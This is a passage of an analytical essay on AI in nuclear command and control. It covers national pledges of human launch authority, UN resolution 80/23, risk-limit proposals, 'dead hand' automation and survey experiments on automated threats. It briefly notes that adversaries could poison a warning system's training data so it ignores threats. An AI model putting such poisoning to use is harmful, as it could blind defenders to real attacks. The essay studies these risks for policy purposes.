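Russia has joined none of the commitments in the table. Its nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, which implies a human choice but sets no limit on the role of machines. On 19 November 2026, Vladimir Putin agreed to a declaration with Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. The declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI or human control.

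India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel are also absent from the table. India announced in 2003 that only a political council under the prime minister could authorise a nuclear strike, and Pakistan gives the decision to a National Command Authority that its prime minister chairs. Both arrangements imply that people decide, but they predate the current debate and specify only who holds the authority, not how software may be used. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it can hardly publish a policy on who or what may launch them.

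North Korea's position is the hardest to reconcile with reserving the launch decision for humans. A 2022 law gives command to the country's leader, but also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. That wording could equally describe a machine that launches by itself or officers with orders to fire if they lose contact. The second arrangement would be predelegation, and would still involve a human.

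### What is in use in 2026

Public evidence suggests that the Pentagon has moved more slowly than its generals implied in speeches. In October 2024 Cotton said that STRATCOM was developing AI decision support tools that would operate under human leadership. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Pentagon had used AI in recent military operations, most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Scharre and Depp thought that some nuclear work was still progressing, such as AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command.

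This is an outside judgement about a secret subject, though the two people who made it follow the subject closely. It also fits the officers' priorities. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force, who spoke alongside Neuman and Gebara, wanted AI to predict when equipment would need maintenance and to spot trends in cyberattacks. Cotton wanted to get intelligence products and a picture of the state of his forces more quickly. He said that STRATCOM would never have a machine like the one in the 1983 film *WarGames*, which comes close to starting a nuclear war. Most of these uses are far removed from the president's decision, and people usually have time to find a mistake in a maintenance forecast.

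But conventional and nuclear work use some of the same intelligence, so AI output can still reach nuclear command through an analyst's ordinary assessment, which is the route that worries Shanahan. Cotton himself called for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". The low priority of nuclear projects is therefore only partly reassuring, because AI is spreading through the planning and intelligence offices that supply the nuclear system.

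### The US–China talks of 2026

Diplomacy on AI sped up in the autumn of 2026, while other nuclear diplomacy went badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February without a successor, and that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain might have better prospects than other nuclear agreements.

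When Xi visited the White House in September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese summary affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks this echoes the 2024 agreement, but unlike that agreement, the statement is about AI in general and does not mention nuclear weapons. She adds that the new arrangements cannot be enforced or verified, and she groups them with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to make rivals more transparent to each other.

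An incident channel could still matter to nuclear command. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a group of American and Chinese security experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to work out whether the other government had attacked. A promise about who launches would be little help in those minutes, but a call explaining that the intrusion was an accident might help if the other side believed it.

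Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. This extends the 2024 affirmation to conventional war but lowers the standard. The 2024 affirmation called for a human to control the decision, while Bessent described AI making the decision with a human involved, which an officer watching a screen might satisfy. He also said, more firmly, that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. Because he was speaking in a television interview, it would be unwise to read his wording as closely as a treaty's.

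The two countries have not settled the matter in an agreed text. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military use. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 sentence therefore remains the two countries' clearest joint statement on nuclear weapons.

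### The main objection and the officers' reply

Critics object that a leader who keeps only the final decision may approve whatever the software has concluded. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 out of the same concern about AI in the wider command system.

Officers who favour AI support still want human oversight of the earlier steps. Neuman wants a human in the loop to check the data, because AI is "only as good as the data that is fed into it". Rose thinks that thorough testing, validation and oversight can reduce the risks. Cotton asked for research into how errors might cascade from one AI model to another. Supporters can add that no president has ever worked from raw data, because officers and older software have always chosen what to pass upward. They also make mistakes, so it is fair to compare AI's selections with theirs.

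That comparison is the right one, and it could favour AI, but the check that Neuman proposes would be hard to carry out. He wants AI to choose the route for an order because a person cannot tell which signals an enemy has compromised, and he wants a person to guard against corrupted data because AI cannot be trusted to notice it. This is consistent, since the first task concerns routes and the second concerns contents. But the person checking the contents would face the same volume of data that made AI necessary, with only a few minutes to work through it. An officer could manage a smaller task, such as comparing the satellite's report with the radar's, if the system still showed them separately. A government that has promised human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" is free to build a system that does not show them separately.

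## The case that a human launch decision is not enough

Critics of the narrow promise argue that a leader in a nuclear crisis decides based on what the command system shows. If AI selects the reports, interprets them and ranks the possible responses, it can shape the leader's choice before the leader considers anything. A promise about who gives the final order does not restrict any of those earlier steps. A state could keep its promise and still launch by mistake because of an error its software made minutes or days earlier.

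People have always filtered the information that reaches presidents, so the critics also have to show that AI filters it less safely than people do. Their arguments for this vary in strength.

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues in a January 2026 commentary that nuclear command offers little data for training or testing, so software may do well in simulations but poorly in real operations. An enemy could also tamper with the training data to make a system ignore particular threats, and the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis. Enemies can deceive officers too, but the next shift may notice, whereas a corrupted model would repeat the mistake on every shift.

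Daryl Kimball, writing in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that leaves out more creative solutions. Kimball also expects AI to leave less time for human judgement. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, made the same point about time at a New York forum in November, according to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). The claim about time is the least settled of these. General Cotton expects the opposite, and faster software leaves a leader less time only if commanders or the adversary use the saved minutes to act sooner.

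The argument is most convincing when AI enters the same decision at several points. Suppose an intelligence office uses a language model to summarise a rival's military exercises, and the model overstates the chance that they are cover for an attack. Briefings repeat the estimate for a week. A satellite then falsely reports missiles, and the warning officers ask, as they should, whether an attack is plausible given the political situation. They answer yes, partly because of the model's mistake. Their answer appears to confirm the satellite report, although nobody has evidence of an attack. One alarmist analyst could do the same damage, but colleagues might disagree. If they all use the same model, they are more likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

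It is unclear how much nuclear command already depends on such tools. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the current head of STRATCOM, who said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help to interpret vast amounts of data. That is hard to reconcile with Scharre and Depp's judgement in June that nuclear uses had become a lower priority. But the commander was describing progress towards an "AI-first" workforce, and the statement could refer to anything from office work to threat assessment.

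### Setting a limit on the risk

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose judging each use of AI by its effect on the chance of a mistaken launch. They want countries to agree that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then to express that goal as a number, such as a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year.

Saltini and Pan borrow their method from civil nuclear regulation. American regulators at first mainly prescribed safety equipment without working out how likely each kind of accident was. Over the following decades they moved towards setting a required result and letting the operator choose how to reach it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the example of a skydiver. A rule can require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying a ripcord or an automatic device. In 1986 the commission set a benchmark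 for reactors, under which a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation. Saltini and Pan treat a human in the loop as one possible safety device, whose value depends on how often it works.

Analysts would estimate the risk with an event tree. The tree begins with an error, such as software reporting an attack that is not happening, and branches at each safeguard that might catch it. Multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails gives the risk from that starting event, and adding the risks from all the starting events gives the total.

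Invented figures can illustrate this. Software falsely reports an attack once in ten years. Backup systems catch 99% of these reports, officers who look at the original sensor data catch 99% of the rest, and the president rejects 99% of what remains. The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million, which is right at the limit. Now suppose the officers and the president see only the software's verdict, and each accepts half of the false reports that reach them. The yearly risk becomes 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 4,000. The president makes the launch decision in both cases, but the risk is 2,500 times as high in the second.

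The result depends almost entirely on how often people catch the error, and nobody knows how often they would in a nuclear crisis. Saltini and Pan concede that the method is weak at assessing human and organisational failures. Experience could not make up for the missing figure, because a command system would have to run for about 30 million years without an accident before its record alone was enough to establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that it met the limit. Reactor engineers avoid this problem by measuring how often individual parts fail and combining the results. A nuclear state could do the same for its sensors and computers, and could test officers in exercises, but an exercise cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack.

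The goal and the numerical limit can also conflict. If a state's present risk is 1 in 100,000 a year and AI would cut it to 1 in a million, the new system meets the goal but still exceeds the limit. If AI would instead raise a present risk of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 20 million, the system stays within the limit but fails the goal. A state would need to know which rule takes priority, and it would probably be sensible to allow the first change because it makes a dangerous system safer.

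Saltini and Pan anticipate some of these difficulties. They would keep several layers of safeguards whatever the calculation showed. They also accept that countries may be unable to estimate the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk too high. They think either finding would be useful because it would show that a promise of human control was inadequate. They want the United States and China to agree on safety objectives first and bring in other states later.

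Drawing the tree would be useful even if the total could not be trusted, because a government would have to list its safeguards and ask which depend on the same software. Neither the Biden–Xi statement nor the American law requires this.

### Adding to the human decision

Other critics regard a human launch decision as a necessary minimum. Isabelle Williams makes this argument in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026). Williams writes that AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and the wider information environment could affect how leaders detect threats and judge an adversary's intentions. Williams argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would mean if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments or needed AI to keep up with events.

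Williams adds that the developers of the most advanced models mostly know little about how nuclear forces work, and that many of the people who run those forces or set policy for them have a poor grasp of the latest AI. An error that would be obvious to someone with both kinds of knowledge could therefore go unnoticed. Governments first need to find out where they are using AI, and Williams recommends fail-safe reviews to do so. The article's examples of AI already in use come from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so they show what is possible in nuclear operations more than what has already happened in those operations.

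Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states formally commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. They would also discuss automated "firebreaks", which are blocks in the command system that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, and they would move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation.

A firebreak could stop a program from sending an order or changing a missile's readiness, because engineers can define and block those actions. A mistaken assessment is harder to block, since it reaches the president through the same channel as a correct one. Dropping prompt retaliation would do more against mistaken assessments, because officers would have time to discover the error. This would help equally whether a program or a person made the mistake.

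### Keeping AI out altogether

Few people seem to publicly defend the stricter conclusion that AI should be barred from warning and decision support. Even states that want to abolish nuclear weapons have asked for human control over command systems that contain AI, rather than for the AI to be removed. The closest proposals exclude AI from a single task, as Senator Gillibrand's bill would do for nuclear targeting.

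Still, the case for excluding AI is reasonable, and parts of it come from the other critics. If a state accepts a strict limit on the risk of mistaken launch but cannot show that an AI system meets it, the cautious choice is to leave the system out. A ban would also be simpler to explain to officers than a rule about how much weight to give a machine's output. Separating AI from older software is difficult but may be manageable. RSIS reserves the term AI for systems that learn from data, and a ban based on this definition would still allow the rule-based software that calculates where a missile will land.

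Saltini and Pan reject such fixed exclusions. They argue that banning one technology does not guarantee that the rest of the system is safe, and may create a false sense of security while other technologies change. Old software can also cause a false alarm. To work, a ban would also have to cover every office whose assessments might reach the president, which includes much of a modern intelligence service. Exclusion is more practical for a few tasks close to the decision, such as recommending a nuclear strike, because a government can list the people and computers involved.

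### General Assembly resolution 80/23

In autumn 2025 Mexico brought the argument to the United Nations in a resolution on AI in nuclear systems. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it as the General Assembly's first attempt to address the risks. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025), written for a disarmament campaign that follows UN debates, calls it an important step against those "terrifying risks."

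The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives two main ways AI could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. First, AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control, cause "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and shorten the time to act. Second, AI's technical limits, including malfunction, enemy intrusion, and biases in its training data and design, could produce false or misleading outputs. The wording is a little confused because it lists automation bias among the faults of data and design, whereas the term normally describes how people treat a machine's output.

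The resolution then does four things:

- It demands that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that contain AI, until they have eliminated the weapons.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they will put this into practice, and affirming that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to inform international forums about these measures voluntarily.
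- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- It places the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, the 81st.

The demand goes further than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers the systems as a whole. But the resolution does not define control or oversight, so a human on the loop might count as "oversight". Its demands also do not mention early warning, although a broad reading of "command, control and communications" would include it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

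The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents. Six of them have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The remaining nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

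RSIS summarises how several of them explained their votes. Russia thought the Assembly should not discuss the subject until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. The resolution does mention benefits, but only for verifying disarmament and making it more transparent. Pakistan complained that the text left out risks beyond nuclear command and overlooked differences in how states run their systems and disclose information about them.

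The French and British votes are the most surprising, because both governments had already promised human control over all critical actions, and the resolution quotes their promise. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, and neither country voted against it or abstained, so their objection was specific to the nuclear text. They may have objected because their own wording lets them decide which actions are critical, while the resolution covers the whole system.

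Klare reports that the United States supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the 2025 version, saying it could lead towards a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". Describing AI's benefits more favourably might have won over France and Britain without changing the American vote.

### The conferences of 2026

The resolution's supporters could press the subject at two treaty conferences in 2026. One was the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties include five nuclear-armed states. That conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The General Assembly's agenda item on the subject came up at the session that opened in September, but its outcome was still unclear in early December.

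The other conference reviewed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for states that join it. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the conference's final day, 4 December. The treaty's 75 parties warned that AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could raise the risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their declaration mentions early warning, which the demands in resolution 80/23 do not. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the clearest statement about warning software came from governments without nuclear weapons.

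### Whether wider limits would make warning less safe

Limits on AI in warning could do serious harm. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian research institute, points out that more accurate information processing could improve early warning, reduce false alarms and perhaps prevent accidental launches. If so, a state that kept AI out of warning would be choosing the more dangerous system, since a mistaken launch is just as deadly when the error is human.

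Wider limits are also hard to define. Human oversight of an entire command system might mean that an officer reads every sensor report, or that an inspector audits the software once a year. It is unclear whether a rule requiring such oversight would apply to a program that predicts when a radar needs repair. RSIS welcomes the resolution but concedes that governments still have to define human control, decide what counts as oversight and work out how to hold anyone accountable for secret systems.

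The vagueness is a good reason to write better rules. It affects the narrower promises too, since France, Britain and the United States have never listed the actions they consider critical. A rule can name the task it covers and a test for compliance. For example, it could require warning systems to show officers the satellite and radar reports separately. Such a rule would not apply to maintenance software or ban the use of AI in warning.

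The safety objection is strong against a complete ban and weaker against the other proposals. Saltini and Pan would accept any system that met their limit, and Williams wants governments to examine how they use AI before they depend on it. The remaining disagreement is about what a state should do while it doesn't know whether a new system is safer than the existing one. The critics would make it wait, because it can install a good system later but cannot undo a nuclear war. But waiting is also risky, because the existing system might raise a false alarm that better software would have caught.

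A state could reduce that risk by running AI alongside the existing process without replacing any of it. Officers would record their own judgement from the separate reports before they saw the software's assessment. If the two disagreed, they would look again. This could catch some human errors while keeping the software's errors out of the officers' initial judgement. It would suit intelligence analysts, who have days, better than American warning teams, who on Blair's timeline have about three minutes to report after a satellite detection.

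## The case for automating retaliation

A few strategists draw the opposite lesson from such short deadlines. They argue that if people cannot decide in time, a nuclear response should not have to wait for them. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) find that very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use. Soviet planners, however, considered an automatic launch system in the 1980s and stopped just short of using one.

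There are two arguments for automating retaliation, and people often treat them as one even though they require different machines. The first is that a machine could guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. This requires a system that works after they are dead. The second is that a machine makes a nuclear threat easier to believe, because fear cannot stop it from retaliating. For that, the system must be one that living leaders cannot stop.

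### Too little time to answer

Two deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), made the best-known American proposal in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They write that submarine-launched missiles had already cut the time an attack takes from the half hour of land-based missiles to about 15 minutes. An engineer they quote thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might cut it to six, and like Blair they fear that stealthy cruise missiles could escape detection. They worry that an enemy would aim such weapons first at the command system. The president could then be killed or cut off before ordering retaliation, and a rival who expected that would have less reason to fear it.

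Lowther and McGiffin consider three remedies before turning to AI. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, for example by moving missiles around on trucks and trains, and decide how to respond afterwards. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they had equally little warning and might agree to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin see drawbacks in all three. The first would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps losing the country's leaders.

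Their fourth option is an AI system that detects an attack, then chooses and orders a response the president has approved in advance. They are less committed to this option than their title suggests. They call AI "no panacea" and concede that software cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars as it learns from repeated games of Go. They also write that their main concern is not which option America picks.

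*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) quickly replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describing the plan as giving AI "control over the launch button". *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), another quick reply, declared in its subtitle that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, who also responded quickly, wanted a more technical debate. They objected both to dismissing such ideas as crazy and to calling for an "automated strategic response system" in so little detail.

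A second article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024), proposes a more specific system. Soon after the election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warning data faster and show the president the pre-chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response by itself. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary about the change. Wherever the system used AI, several algorithms of different designs would have to produce the same assessment before it was passed on, and a person would step in if they did not.

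In automatic mode, the software would decide whether an attack was happening, while the president would have decided in advance how to answer one. Lowther and McGiffin's claim that this design does not give AI decision-making authority is therefore only partly true. Requiring several algorithms to agree would catch some mistakes, but it would help much less if they all relied on the same faulty satellite. Automatic mode would also be hard to reconcile with the principle of positive human action that Congress adopted later in 2024, unless switching the system on counts as such an action.

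The planning session is the most useful part of the proposal. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would first face the choice in a real attack. But a president could rehearse that choice without automating retaliation.

The argument from speed also has a gap, because software saves time only after a sensor has picked something up. Better software might find some faint signals in the data, but it can't find a stealthy missile that leaves no trace there. Automation would therefore help most against weapons that sensors can detect clearly and that arrive within minutes. Even then, American submarines could retaliate later, as long as they received a valid order.

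If the president and the successors die before giving an order, somebody else has to be able to give one. Britain uses the letter of last resort. The United States has used predelegation. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave others launch authority in various circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's paper. The Soviet Union built Perimetr to address the same problem.

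### How Perimetr works

Perimetr, also spelled Perimeter, is the system that journalists call the "Dead Hand". Strictly speaking, the name belongs to a set of rockets that broadcast launch orders, but many people use it for the whole procedure by which Russia could retaliate after losing its leaders. Two of the more careful public accounts are Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited. The documentary record is thin, and both accounts lean on the work of a few earlier researchers. Together with Schwartz and Horowitz's description of the sensors, they suggest the following sequence:

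1. **Activation.** In peacetime the launch system is physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders first have to send a "preliminary command", which connects the system and authorises a reserve command post to act later if certain conditions are met. They might send it during a crisis or after a warning of attack.
2. **Sensors.** Instruments that measure ground tremors, radiation and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
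3. **Check for contact.** Equipment tests whether the leadership can still be reached. If it can, the leaders keep the decision.
4. **Transfer of authority.** If there have been explosions and contact is lost, authority passes to officers in a protected bunker, who can order a launch with their own codes.
5. **Transmission.** Command rockets take off and broadcast the order and the unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

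The fourth step keeps a human in the loop, since no missile is launched until the officers in the bunker give the order. Podvig writes that it is unknown how much freedom they have. Officers instructed to launch whenever the conditions are met would add little to the equipment, but officers allowed to use their judgement could hold back when the evidence looked odd. Podvig thinks that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single nuclear explosion, assuming it was an accident, and an officer with enough latitude could reason the same way.

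Soviet planners considered removing this step. According to the 2001 chapter, the original plan was for the command rockets to launch automatically unless someone sent a stop order within a set time after activation. Podvig describes a version in which the reserve post would have issued the launch order by itself once all the conditions were met. Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss switching on the automatic mode in a "threatening period" and notifying the adversary, which is very close to what Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2024. The idea did not win enough support among Soviet leaders. One reason, according to the chapter, was the danger that nobody could stop the procedure once it had started. Podvig concludes that the command system has never operated in this mode.

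Other accounts make Perimetr sound more automatic. In Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 version, a loss of contact leads to a launch, on the assumption that the leaders are dead. They mention neither the explosions nor the officers. Those details matter a great deal, because communications can fail for many reasons and nuclear explosions are very hard to mistake for anything else.

Less is known about Perimetr today. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) cite an interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, said the system had been improved and was working. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Vladimir Putin told officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably survived, since the conditions that shaped it have not changed, but he allows that some of it may be different.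 Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned launch on warning since 2020. Public sources are not enough to establish whether officers in the bunker still make the decision, or what they are ordered to do.

Perimetr arguably made a launch on a false warning less likely. A Soviet leader who doubted a warning could activate the system and wait. The country would still retaliate if the attack was real, but without explosions there would be no launch. This is the best argument for a dead hand of any kind, and it depends on the system waiting for explosions. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would respond to incoming weapons instead, so a false alarm could set it off. Their proposal is also called a dead hand, but it would automate launch on warning, which Perimetr gave leaders a reason to avoid.

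### Tying one's own hands

The argument from credibility begins with the old problem that a state invites its own destruction if it uses nuclear weapons against another nuclear state. Both governments know this, so the threat is hard to believe, especially when the state making it is trying to take something rather than defend its own survival.

In the 1960s the American strategist Thomas Schelling suggested a way round this. A government can create a risk that a catastrophe will happen without convincing anyone that it would deliberately choose one. One of Schelling's examples is a pair of mountain climbers roped together. Neither can plausibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip becomes more likely, until the other gives in. Another is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws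 the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can still swerve.

Schwartz and Horowitz apply this reasoning to machines. Governments can already commit themselves to retaliating by making public threats, keeping missiles on high alert or giving launch authority to lower-ranking officers. But in each case a person still has to decide to fire, and may refuse. A computer does not take the consequences of a nuclear war into account unless it is programmed to, so a leader who gives it the launch decision removes the chance for someone to back out.

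A threat to retaliate automatically can work even if the other side thinks the machine is probably a bluff. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks a nuclear strike on its territory would be twenty times as bad as abandoning an ally. If abandoning the ally removes the danger, the government should do so once it puts the chance of a strike otherwise above 1 in 20.

But the threatening state runs the same risk, since it would suffer in the war that followed. It also risks the machine firing when nobody has crossed the line. An ideal device would be very likely to launch if the line were crossed and would never launch otherwise. No real system can be that reliable, because its sensors and software will sometimes be wrong about whether the line has been crossed.

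Perimetr was poorly suited to making threats of this kind, which work only if the adversary knows about them. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union made no attempt to explain the basic principles of its nuclear command procedures to the United States. An aggressive state could instead publicize its automation widely to keep territory it had just seized.

### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested that possibility in three survey experiments in Britain. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops in Estonia. In one version he keeps control of the launch, and in the other he announces that AI will launch a weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO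 missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, participants learn that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the second they also learn that the automated system is on.

Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said how strongly they would support or oppose crossing it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by mistake. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

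| Study | Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived risk of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, September 2023 | 800 UK citizens | 12.3 points higher | Lower, with 20% strongly opposed against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| Second, February 2024 | About 1,060 UK citizens | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
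| Third, October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first study, the automated version included a statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that statement from the other two studies because a real system might include an override. Because so few politicians were available for the third study, each read both versions in random order.

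The theory predicts that automation should make the threat more believable, which should make people more willing to back down. Only the first study, which had the most strongly worded threat, found both effects. In the second, people found the automated threat more believable but were not reliably more willing to back down. The politicians were more willing to back down but did not find the threat any more believable.

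Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the politicians' answers. The politicians may have been less certain of their estimates when facing a computer, which they could not bargain with, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more easily forgive a retreat forced by an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test either, and the second has little to do with the strategy of visibly giving up the ability to back down.

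The effect on the politicians was also fairly small. Nine percentage points is about ten people in a sample of 117, and average support moved by only 0.18 on the seven-point scale. Even among the public in the first study, between 42% and 47% still supported crossing the line, depending on the version they read.

The earlier version of the paper also compares these threats with a vague warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. After that warning, the politicians put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3%. Making the nuclear threat explicit added about four points to their estimate, and automating it added about half a point more. Automation had a larger effect on their support for crossing the line, which was 13.3 points lower after the automated threat than after the vague warning. Most of that drop came from automating the threat.

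Schwartz and Horowitz expected an automated nuclear threat to backfire by making the British public more fearful of Russia and more supportive of military spending than an ordinary nuclear threat would. They found no significant difference, which makes automation look more tempting. This may be because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed those attitudes close to their limit.

The surveys also left out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing an adversary that the system exists and is switched on. Participants were simply told that it was. They also answered without time pressure and had no advisers, allies or frightened constituents to deal with. The results are reasonable evidence that automation could influence some people in a crisis, but weak evidence about what a British cabinet would do.

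Schwartz and Horowitz write that their findings do "not at all suggest" that states should adopt automation, and they study it because an adversary might be tempted to adopt it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for general readers, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO governments to avoid such systems. They want those governments to rehearse their response to an automated threat and to seek a binding agreement against automated launch, although they doubt that anyone could verify it.

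### Accidents, overrides and bluffs

How easily an automated system could fire by mistake depends on what sets it off and on where the last human decision comes.

| System | What sets it off | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Perimetr, as Podvig describes it | Nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leaders | Officers in a bunker order the launch |
| Automatic mode in Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 proposal | Sensors report incoming weapons | The president switches the system to automatic |
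| Russian system in the Estonia scenario | Sensors report NATO missiles or strike aircraft | Putin switches the system on |

The system in the Estonia scenario is the most dangerous of the three. Strike aircraft take off all the time, even for training, and would do so constantly near a war zone. A program that mistook a patrol for an attack would start a nuclear war over an event that most officers would have checked first. People have caught false alarms in the past, but this system would leave nobody able to do so.

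An enemy could also tamper with the system. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers might set off a launch or prevent a justified one. They cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which military officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system. Many did, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups able to do so went on to launch a nuclear attack. Automating the launch would give attackers more reason to look for such weaknesses.

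Without an override, nobody can stop a mistaken launch, but including one undermines the argument from credibility. If Putin can switch the machine off, he has not committed himself to retaliating, and NATO can hope that he will switch it off at the last minute, just as it can hope that he will not carry out an ordinary threat.

The argument from survival does not face this dilemma. A system meant to retaliate if leaders are killed is no less effective if they can cancel it while they are alive. It also loses little by leaving the final decision to officers in a bunker, provided that they survive and can communicate. A state that only wants to guarantee retaliation therefore has no good reason to remove people from the decision, unless it doubts that those officers would obey.

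A government that automates retaliation must also convince its adversary that it has done so. In the game of chicken, the other driver can see the steering wheel fly out of the window, but an adversary cannot see a launch program. The government would be unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a flaw in it. If automated threats work, governments also have a reason to pretend that they have automated. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more plausible from a leader who was losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army. Spies might also provide some evidence.

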